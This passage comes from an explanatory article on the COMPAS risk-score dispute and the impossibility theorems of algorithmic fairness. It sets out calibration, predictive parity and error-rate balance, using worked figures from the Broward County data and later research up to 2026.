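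ProPublica answered "Not so" in its technical reply, saying that it had reported differences in true and false positive rates. That accurately describes its calculations, but not its labels. Its accompanying article for general readers described 349 of "the 1,488 categorized as higher risk" as white defendants with no new arrest, and concluded that 45% of black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23% of white ones. But 1,488 is the number of white defendants with no new arrest. Only 854 white defendants had the higher-risk label, and 41% of those were false positives. Northpointe was right about the wording, but correcting it does not change the gap in false positive rates.

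### How similar is "similar"?

Northpointe defined predictive parity as similar predictive values but didn't say how large a difference would still count as similar. Hamilton points out that Northpointe also didn't test whether the differences it found were statistically significant.

The report contained enough information to do so for the NPV. The white NPV divided by the black NPV is about 1.09, and Northpointe gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.15 for this ratio. The interval excludes 1, which would mean equal NPVs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The same method applied to the counts above gives a ratio of about 1.06 for the PPVs, with an interval from just under 1.00 to 1.14, so the evidence for a difference there is weaker. Hamilton, using a somewhat different sample of 5,278 black and white defendants, found both differences significant.

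With thousands of defendants, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to be important. If Northpointe had used the 80% rule that US agencies apply to selection rates, COMPAS would have passed on both predictive values. It would also have passed narrowly on the false omission rate, where 29% divided by 35% is about 0.82. If the company had required that there be no statistically detectable difference, COMPAS would have failed on the negative predictive value. Without a tolerance fixed in advance, COMPAS could be judged either to pass or to fail a requirement that the values be "similar".

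Black defendants with the lower-risk label had new arrests more often than white defendants with the same label, so the NPV was lower for black defendants. Among defendants with the higher-risk label, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had new arrests. Hamilton treats the lower NPV as a disparate impact on black defendants. But if arrests measured offending equally well in both groups, both departures from predictive parity would mean that COMPAS was slightly lenient towards black defendants. The gaps may not be evidence of leniency if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct.

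### The regression test on the same defendants

Criminologists then ran the test that psychologists had used on admission exams. Flores and colleagues circulated a rejoinder to ProPublica in July, and the journal *Federal Probation* published a revised version in September. They worried that an unsound accusation of bias would discredit risk assessment in general, just when both parties in Congress supported reducing imprisonment. They argued that existing decisions might well be more biased than the scores and that black defendants could gain most from reform. They didn't endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing.

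Flores and colleagues used 5,278 of ProPublica's black and white defendants and first compared arrest rates within Northpointe's three categories:

| Category | Any new arrest: white | Any new arrest: black | New violent arrest: white | New violent arrest: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

The rates for general recidivism were close in the medium and high categories but less close in the low category. Black defendants had noticeably more arrests for violence in every category.

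Flores and colleagues then ran regressions using Cleary's method. In the first, which predicted new arrests from age, gender and race, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for black defendants as for white. When they added the COMPAS decile, that ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer significant. The interaction between race and decile had an odds ratio of 0.99, so the odds of a new arrest rose by almost the same factor with each decile for both races. They concluded that a given score "translates into roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" for black and white defendants. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.70 for black and 0.69 for white defendants.

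This was the most direct evidence so far that COMPAS was close to equal calibration, but it does not prove exact equality. Judging by how little race improved the model's fit, the data are compatible with odds of arrest up to about 1.2 times as high for black defendants at the same score, age and gender, which would raise a 50% chance of arrest to about 55%. The regression also holds age and gender constant, whereas equal calibration compares everyone with the same score.

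Much of the 6-point gap in the low category could come from grouping the deciles, so the gap may be consistent with a race ratio near 1. ProPublica's charts show that white defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale, while black defendants' scores were spread fairly evenly. Within the low category, white defendants were therefore more likely than black defendants to have scores of 1 or 2 rather than 3 or 4.

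Flores and colleagues raised several other objections to ProPublica's work, some stronger than others. They said the general recidivism scale was meant for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a reason to doubt Broward's use of the scale, but since the county did use it for these defendants, the scale's performance there was a fair subject for study.

They also objected that ProPublica had forced three categories into two and had counted medium-risk defendants as predicted recidivists. They recommended repeating the analysis with only the high category flagged. Their own results at that threshold, a score of 8, were these:

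| Rate at a threshold of 8 | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 14% | 5% |
| FNR | 62% | 80% |
| PPV | 75% | 73% |
| NPV | 56% | 65% |

Raising the threshold lowers the FPR in both groups and shrinks the difference between them from 20 points to 9. But it also makes black defendants with no new arrest almost three times as likely as white ones to have the label, up from about twice as likely. ProPublica ran this check in May and found FPRs of 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The choice of threshold did not create the disparity, but it does affect how well the scores meet Northpointe's standard, since raising it moves the PPVs closer together and the NPVs further apart.

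Their criticism of ProPublica's survival analysis was stronger. ProPublica had found that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, compared with 2.99 times for black defendants, and concluded that the score was "performing differently among racial subgroups". The difference had a p-value of 0.0574, above the usual cutoff of 0.05 despite a sample of more than 10,000 people. ProPublica's coefficients also point to a less damaging interpretation, that the contrast between high and low risk is smaller for black defendants mainly because low-risk black defendants were arrested more often than low-risk white defendants. The coefficients imply that, at any given time, low-risk black defendants had new arrests at about 1.3 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, and high-risk black defendants at about 1.1 times the rate of high-risk white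 defendants.

### ProPublica's reply from the defendant's side

ProPublica published two replies to Northpointe in July and stood by its conclusions. It accepted that if more black defendants are arrested again, more of them would be expected to get the higher-risk label. But it called this "not the whole story", because the tool looks different to the people who are wrongly labeled.

Among Broward defendants who had no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received the higher-risk label. It did not help them that the label was equally reliable, on average, for everyone who received it. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and yet biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, linked the point to due process, whose purpose is to protect people from false accusation. On this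 view, the FPR matters because it describes how an institution's mistakes affect people who gave it no cause for harsher treatment, and the harm to them is no smaller because nobody can identify them in advance.

ProPublica's other new arguments were weaker. It noted that COMPAS labeled 59% of black defendants higher-risk, although only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants higher-risk, although 39% had one. It concluded that the software overestimated the number of black reoffenders and underestimated the number of white ones. But this result depends on the threshold. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, but a threshold of 8 flags only 27% and 11% of them. By ProPublica's reasoning, the same scores would then underestimate the number of reoffenders in both groups. A medium score is not a prediction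 that a person will be arrested, so the number of people with medium or high scores need not match the number arrested.

In its technical reply, ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which it said were independent of the base rate. The positive likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows the opposite, since the positive predictive value (the share of defendants with higher scores who reoffended) was 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants.

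The likelihood ratio measures how far the label changes the odds of a new arrest, not how high they end up:

odds of arrest given the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

For white defendants, the odds before the label are 966 / 1,488, or 0.65. Multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, a probability of 59%. For black defendants, the odds start at 1,901 / 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or 63%. The label is more informative about white defendants in that it raises their probability of arrest by 20 points, compared with 12 for black defendants. White defendants with the label are still slightly less likely to be arrested than black defendants with the same label.

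ProPublica answered some of Northpointe's technical complaints more successfully. Northpointe had found overlapping time intervals in the data for the survival analysis. ProPublica acknowledged the error but said it affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the results. It also objected that smoothing the curves Northpointe used to show equal accuracy hid differences between the races at particular scores. COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so there was little reason to smooth the curves.

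### A score of seven

In October, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and two colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley compared the two standards for a general audience in a *Washington Post* article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016). They reanalysed about 5,000 of PropPublica's cases, measuring reoffending by new arrests. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates for the two groups were approximately equal at all ten scores. The scores were also informative, since 81% of people with the highest score reoffended, compared with 22% of people with the lowest.

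In the same data, 42% of black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 22% of white defendants. These figures differ slightly from ProPublica's 45% and 23% because the sample is smaller. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explained that this disparity follows from the first finding when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, as they did here (52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants). No score could therefore have satisfied both sides. Other researchers were proving a general form of this result at about the same time.

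Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it would be hard to call a score fair if it failed Northpointe's standard. To shrink the gap ProPublica had found, one could give white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants, but most people would regard that as unequal treatment. This is probably the best argument for Northpointe's side, and it doesn't depend on the judge's convenience. It assumes that "equally risky" means equally likely to be arrested, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that biased or uneven policing could make this false. They also noted that Northpointe's refusal to disclose how it calculates the scores made it impossible to fully assess their fairness.

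They also did not accept that the higher rate of false positives among black defendants had to be tolerated, and they proposed changing what happens to people with high scores. For example, a county could replace money bail with electronic monitoring so that nobody would go to jail unnecessarily. Black defendants who would not reoffend would still receive the higher-risk label more often than white defendants who would not reoffend, but the label would do them less harm.

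## The impossibility results of 2016 and 2017

Two papers from the autumn of 2016 explain why no score could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica. Chouldechova studied yes-or-no labels, and Kleinberg and colleagues studied scores that represent probabilities. Both found that, except in a few special cases, when two groups have different base rates and a prediction means the same thing in each group, its error rates must differ between them. Psychologists had found the same conflict in the 1970s, but the new proofs were simpler and needed no assumption about how scores are distributed.

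### An identity from the two-by-two table

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The label catches a share 1 − FNR of the people who have it, so

true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN.

For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, so

false positives = (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN.

Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives Chouldechova's identity:

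FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

This relation requires no assumptions about the score or the people, so it holds for any label that correctly flags at least one person with the outcome. Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they generally cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

The black defendants in Broward County had a base rate of 51%, a PPV of 63% and an FNR of 28%. The three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448, which matches the 45% that ProPublica reported. If white defendants had the same PPV and FNR but kept their own base rate of 39%, the first factor would fall to 0.649 and their FPR would be about 27%. A label that was equally reliable for both races, and equally good at identifying people with a new arrest, would still have flagged 45% of the black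 defendants with no new arrest and only about 27% of the white ones.

The actual FPR for white defendants was 23%, so by this calculation the difference in base rates produces 17 of the 21 percentage points between the races. The remaining 4 points are the net result of two smaller, opposing effects. White defendants' higher FNR would lower their FPR from 27% to 20%, and their slightly lower PPV raises it to 23%. The calculation takes the base rates as given and does not explain why they differ.

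Predictive parity and error rate balance can both hold despite different base rates if there are no false positives, an exception that many summaries leave out. Suppose a court labels defendants higher-risk only when it is certain about them. In one group of 100, 50 people will have a new arrest and the court flags 25 of them. In another group of 100, 40 will have a new arrest and the court flags 20 of them. It flags nobody else, so in both groups the PPV is 100%, the FPR is zero and the FNR is 50%. The base rate drops out of the identity because the factor (1 − PPV) / PPV is zero.

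The exception disappears if the NPVs must be equal too. In the example, 25 of the 75 people with the lower-risk label in one group have a new arrest, and 20 of the 80 in the other, so the NPVs are 67% and 75%. By the same reasoning as before, equal NPVs and equal error rates can coexist only if there are no false negatives. A label with neither kind of error is a perfect prediction. (A label that is always wrong also escapes the identity, but nobody would use one.)

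### The theorem about scores

A threshold throws information away, and one might hope that the conflict comes from the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that it does not. They kept the full score and replaced the two error rates with conditions on averages:

- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

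They proved that a score can meet both conditions and also be calibrated within groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Under calibration within groups, a share s of the people with score s have the outcome. In each bin, then, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome. Adding up all the bins shows that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score among the group's members without the outcome and y the average among those with it. Then

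(1 − p)x + py = p.

For each group this is a straight line in x and y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) has to lie on both lines. Rearranging gives

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y),

and for two different values of p the right-hand sides agree only when y = 1, which makes x = 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, an average of 1 means that everybody with the outcome scored exactly 1, and an average of 0 means that everybody else scored 0. That is perfect prediction.

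Suppose that, at Broward's base rates, a calibrated score averages 0.6 for people with a new arrest in both groups. The formula then gives an average for people with no new arrest of 0.42 among black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants. A designer could narrow this gap only by making the averages for people with a new arrest differ between the groups or by giving up calibration.

The proof assumes calibration within groups, so an analyst has to convert COMPAS deciles into arrest rates before applying it. The theorem otherwise covers scores whether or not they use group membership, including scores with an element of chance and the estimates of human judges. It also covers yes-or-no labels, if each label's score is the outcome rate among people who receive it. Calibration within groups then means equal PPV and equal NPV across groups, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues need no exception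 for labels without false positives.

They also point out that the conflict is not specific to crime. If more women than men carry some disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must give estimates that are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or give healthy people of one sex higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or give carriers of one sex higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

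Real scores never meet such conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a proportional error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This function shrinks to zero as ε does, but slowly. At an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. Broward's base rates differ by 0.12, so a score that met all three conditions to within 1% would have to be close to perfect. At an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules out any score in Broward. The approximate theorem therefore rules out very close equality but leaves open whether a court could achieve gaps of a few percentage points.

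### From error gaps to penalty gaps

An inequality in error rates matters more if something happens to the people with the label. Chouldechova modelled this with a simple sentencing rule, under which everyone with the lower-risk label receives the minimum penalty and everyone with the higher-risk label the maximum. Among people with no new arrest, the average penalties of black and white defendants then differ by

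(maximum − minimum) × (black FPR − white FPR),

and among people with a new arrest they differ by

(maximum − minimum) × (white FNR − black FNR).

If defendants classified as high-risk were jailed for 12 months and the rest released, Broward's error rates imply that black defendants with no new arrest would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Among those with a new arrest, black defendants would serve 2.4 months more. Predictive parity does not prevent these differences. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies it generally has a higher FPR and a lower FNR in the group with the higher base rate, and under this rule both lead to longer average jail time for that group.

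Chouldechova then matched the charges in the Broward data to Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges and calculated the sentences that would follow. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same recidivism outcome at every level of charge except the most serious, where the sample was small. The pattern was the same when the sentence rose gradually with the decile score instead of jumping at a threshold. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among defendants with few prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. These sentences are hypothetical, and real judges have discretion. Whether the errors harm black defendants also depends on what the high-risk label is used for. If a probation service used it to offer help, the same error rates would benefit black defendants more than white defendants.

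Because a designer generally cannot equalize PPV, FPR and FNR across groups with different base rates, Chouldechova set out three compromises. The figures below show the result of each for black defendants in Broward, using the white defendants' rates (PPV 59%, FPR 23%, FNR 48%) as the target.

| What the designer equalizes | What has to differ | Result for black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and FPR | FNR | FNR of about 68%, against 48% for white defendants |
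| PPV and FNR | FPR | FPR of about 38%, against 23% |
| FPR and FNR | PPV | PPV of about 70%, against 59% |

Under the first option, the label would miss about 1,290 of the 1,901 black defendants with a new arrest, up from 532. Chouldechova thought the third option might be preferable in some cases, because the first two reduce the disparity among people with one outcome and may increase it among people with the other. Setting a different threshold for each group is one way to carry out the third option. Chouldechova also noted that allowing the PPVs to differ even modestly makes the range of possible error rates quite large.

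### Keeping one error rate equal

Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether a calibrated score could satisfy just one of the two balance conditions. One might be enough in some settings. For example, a court might care mostly about people it wrongly flags, and a hospital about patients it misses. Two of the three researchers took up the question with new collaborators in *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), which showed that a calibrated score can sometimes satisfy one condition, but with unattractive consequences.

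Their method withholds information. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B have the outcome, and both groups have calibrated scores. People without the outcome have an average score of 0.30 in A and 0.24 in B. To close this gap, the designer picks 37.5% of B's members at random and replaces their scores with 0.40, the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because 40% of a random sample of B have the outcome. The average score for B's members without the outcome rises to 0.30, matching A's.

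Nobody in group A benefits from this. Group B's scores are now less accurate, and a coin toss decides which of its members lose their original scores. The other disparity has also grown, from 6 points to 15. People with the outcome previously averaged 0.70 in A and 0.64 in B, and B's average has now dropped to 0.55. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method can achieve better error rates as long as group A's scores cannot be improved, because a calibrated score has to lie on its group's line and only one point on B's line has the required average. They also proved that meeting a second, different condition of this kind requires perfect prediction, even if each condition concerns only a weighted sum of the two errors.

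*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes controlling how much information the classifier may use about each group's members. This achieves calibration and equalizes one error rate without withholding scores at random. It answers the complaint that random withholding is arbitrary, but it still equalizes only one error rate.

Pleiss and colleagues found that even one condition could not be met with COMPAS. The Broward table shows why. If each label becomes a score equal to the arrest rate among the black defendants who received it (0.63 or 0.35), black defendants with no new arrest average about 0.48. The least informative calibrated score for white defendants gives them all the base rate, 0.39. Withholding information cannot raise the average for white defendants with no new arrest above that, so it cannot make the two averages equal. The remaining remedy is a better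 predictor for black defendants, built with more data or more relevant information. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that in practice it may be wiser to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

The proofs so far require both calibration and equal error rates of the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar noticed that a risk assessment often has two outputs, a score and a yes-or-no recommendation, and that a designer can require the score to be calibrated and the recommendation to have equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), they worked out when both requirements can be met.

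If a score is calibrated within each group and the recommendation is positive at or above a cutoff c, then the people in each group with a positive recommendation have the outcome at an average rate, the PPV, of at least c. By the same argument, the NPV in each group must exceed 1 − c. The PPVs don't have to be equal across groups. Conversely, any recommendation that meets these conditions can come from a calibrated score, because the designer can set each person's score to the outcome rate among people in their group with the same recommendation.

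For instance, suppose a court achieves an FPR of 24% and an FNR of 52% for both races. With Broward's base rates, the arrest rates would be these:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label | 68% | 56% |
| Lower-risk label | 42% | 31% |

If the four percentages serve as the scores, they are calibrated within each group, a single cutoff of 0.54 separates the higher-risk people from the others, and the error rates are equal. A cutoff of 0.60 would fail because the PPV for the white group is too low, and the court would need different error rates or better data. More informative data make more solutions workable.

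Reich and Vijaykumar used the cutoff of 0.54 on the COMPAS data. Their algorithm first finds the equal error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss, then the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates. It eliminated the racial gap in error rates and preserved calibration. In a second test, on survey data about whether people could pay their rent and bills, applicants who would pay had a 73% chance of approval whether or not they had education beyond secondary school. This raised the lender's loss slightly, from 0.517 to 0.532 on the paper's scale. Leaving sensitive information out of the model raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered approval rates for both groups.

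This result shows that calibrated scores and equal error rates can be compatible, contrary to a common overstatement. It does less to settle the argument between Northpointe and ProPublica. Northpointe had defended the predictive values of a label, and in the table, black defendants with the higher-risk label have a 68% chance of arrest, while white defendants with it have a 56% chance. As Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge, equal error rates still require unequal predictive values. Their method also has to assign some scores partly at random.

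### How large the gaps have to be

Bell and colleagues doubted that exact equality was ever the practical goal. An agency might accept a difference of 5 percentage points, and the approximate theorem of 2016 rules out little when differences that large are allowed. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), they used a computer to count, in steps of one percentage point, the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that are arithmetically possible for two groups. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when these three measures had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The combinations were most numerous when both base rates were near 50%.

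Broward's base rates, 12 points apart, fall within that range, and a suitable combination is easy to find:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 20% | 17% |
| FNR | 65% | 60% |
| PPV | 65% | 60% |
| NPV | 54% | 68% |

In the first three rows, the two groups differ by no more than 5 points, but their NPVs, which Bell and colleagues do not constrain, differ by 14. The label for black defendants is also worse than one the county already had, since COMPAS with a threshold of 8 gave them an FPR of 14% and an FNR of 62%, both lower than in the table. The near-equality here comes from making more mistakes about black defendants than necessary.

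Bell and colleagues also looked for near-equality in five real datasets. For each, a program searched for a set of people to flag that kept all three rates close across groups, with at most 70% of the flags correct. It often succeeded. When predicting employment in census data from New York, it found such sets by sex and by race, no matter how many people were to be flagged. It found none for a Ukrainian school examination in German, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, it succeeded only when flagging 5% to 10% of patients.

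But the search had access to the true outcomes. It shows that a suitable set of people exists, and Bell and colleagues reason that some model could therefore select it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could find the same set if it had to predict the outcomes, which is harder. Bell and colleagues also note that dividing people by race and sex together makes the largest difference in base rates at least as large as dividing them by either alone, and usually larger, so near-equality becomes harder to reach.

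An exact account of the trade came from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group. Its mean squared error is the average squared difference between score and outcome. For such a score,

weighted calibration gaps + weighted balance gaps = mean squared error × difference in group share.

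The last term is the group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. The weights are larger for scores and outcomes that are common and in which both groups are well represented. If every gap on the left is zero, one of the factors on the right must be zero too, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal, as the 2016 theorem states.

The Broward labels can serve as an example. Among black and white defendants together, 62% of those with the higher-risk label and 32% of those with the lower-risk label had a new arrest, so let 0.62 and 0.32 be the scores. The mean squared error is 0.2262. Black defendants were 66.3% of the people with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without, a difference of 0.1163. The product is 0.0263, and it divides up as follows:

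| Gap, black minus white | Size | Weight | Size × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest rate with the higher-risk label | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Arrest rate with the lower-risk label | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Average score with no new arrest | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Average score with a new arrest | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The differences in predictive value that Northpointe considered negligible make up 44% of the total. If COMPAS had satisfied predictive parity exactly, at the same level of accuracy, the balance gaps that ProPublica objected to would have had to be almost 80% larger.

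Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are more compatible than people suppose. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness. In their experiments on standard datasets, many fairness methods mostly moved unfairness from one kind to another. The total can understate unfairness, however, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A score could be biased against black defendants at some levels and against white defendants at others and still have a small total.

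Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid this cancellation by measuring information instead. For them, the deviation from sufficiency is the amount a person's group reveals about the outcome once the score is known. The deviation from separation, their name for error rate balance, is the amount the group reveals about the score once the outcome is known. Neither quantity can be negative. With the standard measure of information, they are linked by the equation

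deviation from sufficiency − deviation from separation = I(group; outcome) − I(group; score),

where I stands for the information that one variable carries about another.

Benger and Ligett plotted the smallest achievable deviation from sufficiency against each level of deviation from separation, and proved that the curve is convex. When the data contain everything that links group to outcome, the curve slopes downward and reaches zero. In that case, a designer who starts from perfect calibration may be able to improve error balance by a relatively large amount while losing only a little calibration. The size of the improvement depends on the data, since a convex curve can be nearly straight.

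If the data contain less information about a person's group than the outcome does, no score built from them can satisfy sufficiency. This can happen when a designer removes race from the data to try to make a score fair. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, had used similar measures for cases in which one criterion holds exactly. When error rate balance holds exactly, reducing the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels increases the deviation from sufficiency by the same amount.

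### Which group has the higher false positive rate

Chouldechova's identity implies that some error rate must differ between the groups, but not which one or which group it favours. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, derives the direction of the difference from two further assumptions. The score must be equally calibrated in both groups, with the outcome becoming more frequent as the score rises. The proportion of one group receiving a given score, divided by the proportion of the other group receiving it, must also rise with the score. In Broward, for example, black defendants were underrepresented at decile 1 relative to white defendants, and increasingly overrepresented toward decile 10.

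Under these assumptions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR and a lower FNR at every threshold that puts some people on each side. Camp also proved a minimum size for the disparity. Either the ratio of the FNRs is at least as large as the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the FPRs is at least as large as the ratio of the shares without the outcome. For Broward these minimums are 1.31 and 1.25, and COMPAS exceeded both, with ratios of 1.71 and 1.91.

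Under the same assumptions, the group with the higher base rate will have a higher PPV and a lower NPV, except in special cases where the groups' values are equal. The Broward data show this pattern, so COMPAS departs from predictive parity in the direction that an equally calibrated score would. Under Camp's assumptions, Northpointe's defenders could not in general have had both versions of the criterion, exact calibration at every decile and exact predictive parity at a threshold.

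Camp takes the results to mean that differences in error rates are weak evidence of whether a model is unfair, since they follow from how risk is distributed. The theorem does not establish this. It shows that the disparity is predictable, but a predictable disparity may still harm the people it affects.

### Changing the base rates or the outcome

Equal base rates are the only exception to the impossibility results that doesn't require a perfect predictor, and some recent work tries to bring them about. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how a classifier will treat them. Base rates then depend on the classifier and the stakes of its decisions. A designer can first equalize the error rates, then adjust the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate, which produces predictive parity.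 But if compliance is harder for one group, that group has to face higher stakes for the same classification. In court, this could mean punishing one race more heavily for the same label, which would also be unfair.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) transforms the data to resemble an imagined world in which group membership no longer affects the outcome. The fairness criteria are compatible in that world by design, but they still conflict for predictions about the actual world.

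The theorems also assume a yes-or-no outcome. Benger and Ligett construct a case with eight possible outcomes in which sufficiency and separation hold together. Each person tosses three coins, which land heads half the time in one group and a quarter of the time in the other, and the outcome is the exact sequence. A predictor that reveals only the number of heads satisfies sufficiency because, within each group, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. It satisfies separation because the sequence determines the number of heads. The prediction is still imperfect, since one head leaves three possible sequences. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility does not necessarily carry over to predictions of a quantity, such as income. These exceptions don't apply to predicting arrest within two years, because that outcome is yes-or-no.

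### A standard entry in the literature

In early 2017, Chouldechova still expected many readers to be most familiar with statistical parity, which requires the same proportion of each group to receive the positive label. Predictive parity and calibration were less familiar, and the COMPAS dispute and the impossibility proofs introduced them to more readers. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers had "rediscovered" calibration. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a general survey from 2020, gave calibration its own entry and cited eight works for the impossibility of combining it with other criteria or extending it to several groups. Bell and colleagues describe the impossibility theorem as foundational to the field.

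The usual statement of the theorem combines parts of the two original papers. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, for example, states that predictive parity is incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates unless groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The three criteria come from Chouldechova, and the two exceptions come from Kleinberg and colleagues. The combined statement is strictly correct only if predictive parity includes equal negative predictive values.

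The criteria have also spread through software. According to Camp, popular toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas report ratios of such rates between groups, and some include instructions that a fair model keeps these ratios between 80% and 125%. On the Broward figures, COMPAS would pass that check for PPV and NPV but fail it for FPR and FNR.

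## From calibrated scores to yes/no decisions, 2016 to 2026

A risk score can have many levels, but a court usually has to detain or release, and a bank has to lend or refuse. The October 2016 draft of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* assumed that if a score means the same thing in every group at every level, a yes/no label based on it will too. Chouldechova called it "easily verified" that an equally calibrated score has the same PPV above a threshold in every group.

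In the February 2017 revision, Chouldechova dropped the claim and noted that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold. This can't happen if the score has only two values, because then everyone above the threshold has the same score.

The correction did not affect the identity linking base rate, PPV and error rates, because the identity starts from the PPV. But the draft had also used the false step to argue that a calibrated score must produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. This doesn't follow for yes/no labels. Reich and Vijaykumar's scores, described above, are calibrated in both groups and yield recommendations with equal error rates, which would be impossible if calibration forced the PPVs to match. The revised paper treats calibration and predictive parity separately. Chouldechova found the COMPAS deciles approximately calibrated, with predictive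 parity at thresholds of 5 and above.

### How equal calibration produces unequal PPVs

Suppose a score gives everyone's true risk of a new arrest, and that risk is always 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2. Two invented groups of 100 people have these scores:

| Score (true risk) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 70 |

A court flags everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. In group A it flags 40 people, of whom 18 + 12 = 30 are expected to have a new arrest, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 75%. In group B it flags 30 people, of whom 4.5 + 15 = 19.5 are expected to have a new arrest, so the PPV is 65%. The PPV is 10 percentage points lower in group B even though the score is perfectly calibrated within both groups and the court treats everyone with the same score alike.

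For a score that is calibrated within groups, a group's PPV is simply the average score of its flagged members:

PPV of group a = average of S among members of a with S ≥ t.

Half of the flagged people in group A have a score of 0.9, compared with a sixth of those in group B, so the average score of flagged people is higher in A. The false omission rate is 20% in both groups, but only because everyone below the threshold happens to have the same risk.

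The court could raise group B's PPV to 75% by flagging only 5 of the 25 people with a score of 0.6. The other 20 would go unflagged, although everyone in group A with the same risk is flagged. Moving those 20 to the lower-risk label would also make that label less reliable in group B, raising the false omission rate from 20% to about 29%. Predictive parity would then hold, but the court would be treating people with equal risks differently and would have created a new gap between the groups' NPVs.

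Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) showed in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that even if the same scores occur in both groups, a common threshold is certain to equalize the PPVs only if it flags only people with the highest score. In the example, the court would have to flag only people with a score of 0.9.

Even when two groups have equal base rates, which removes the conflict in the impossibility theorems, applying the same threshold to calibrated scores can give different PPVs. If half of one group has a risk of 0.9 and half a risk of 0.1, while another group is split evenly between 0.6 and 0.4, both have a base rate of 50%. A threshold of 0.5 gives a PPV of 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

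### Infra-marginality and the outcome test

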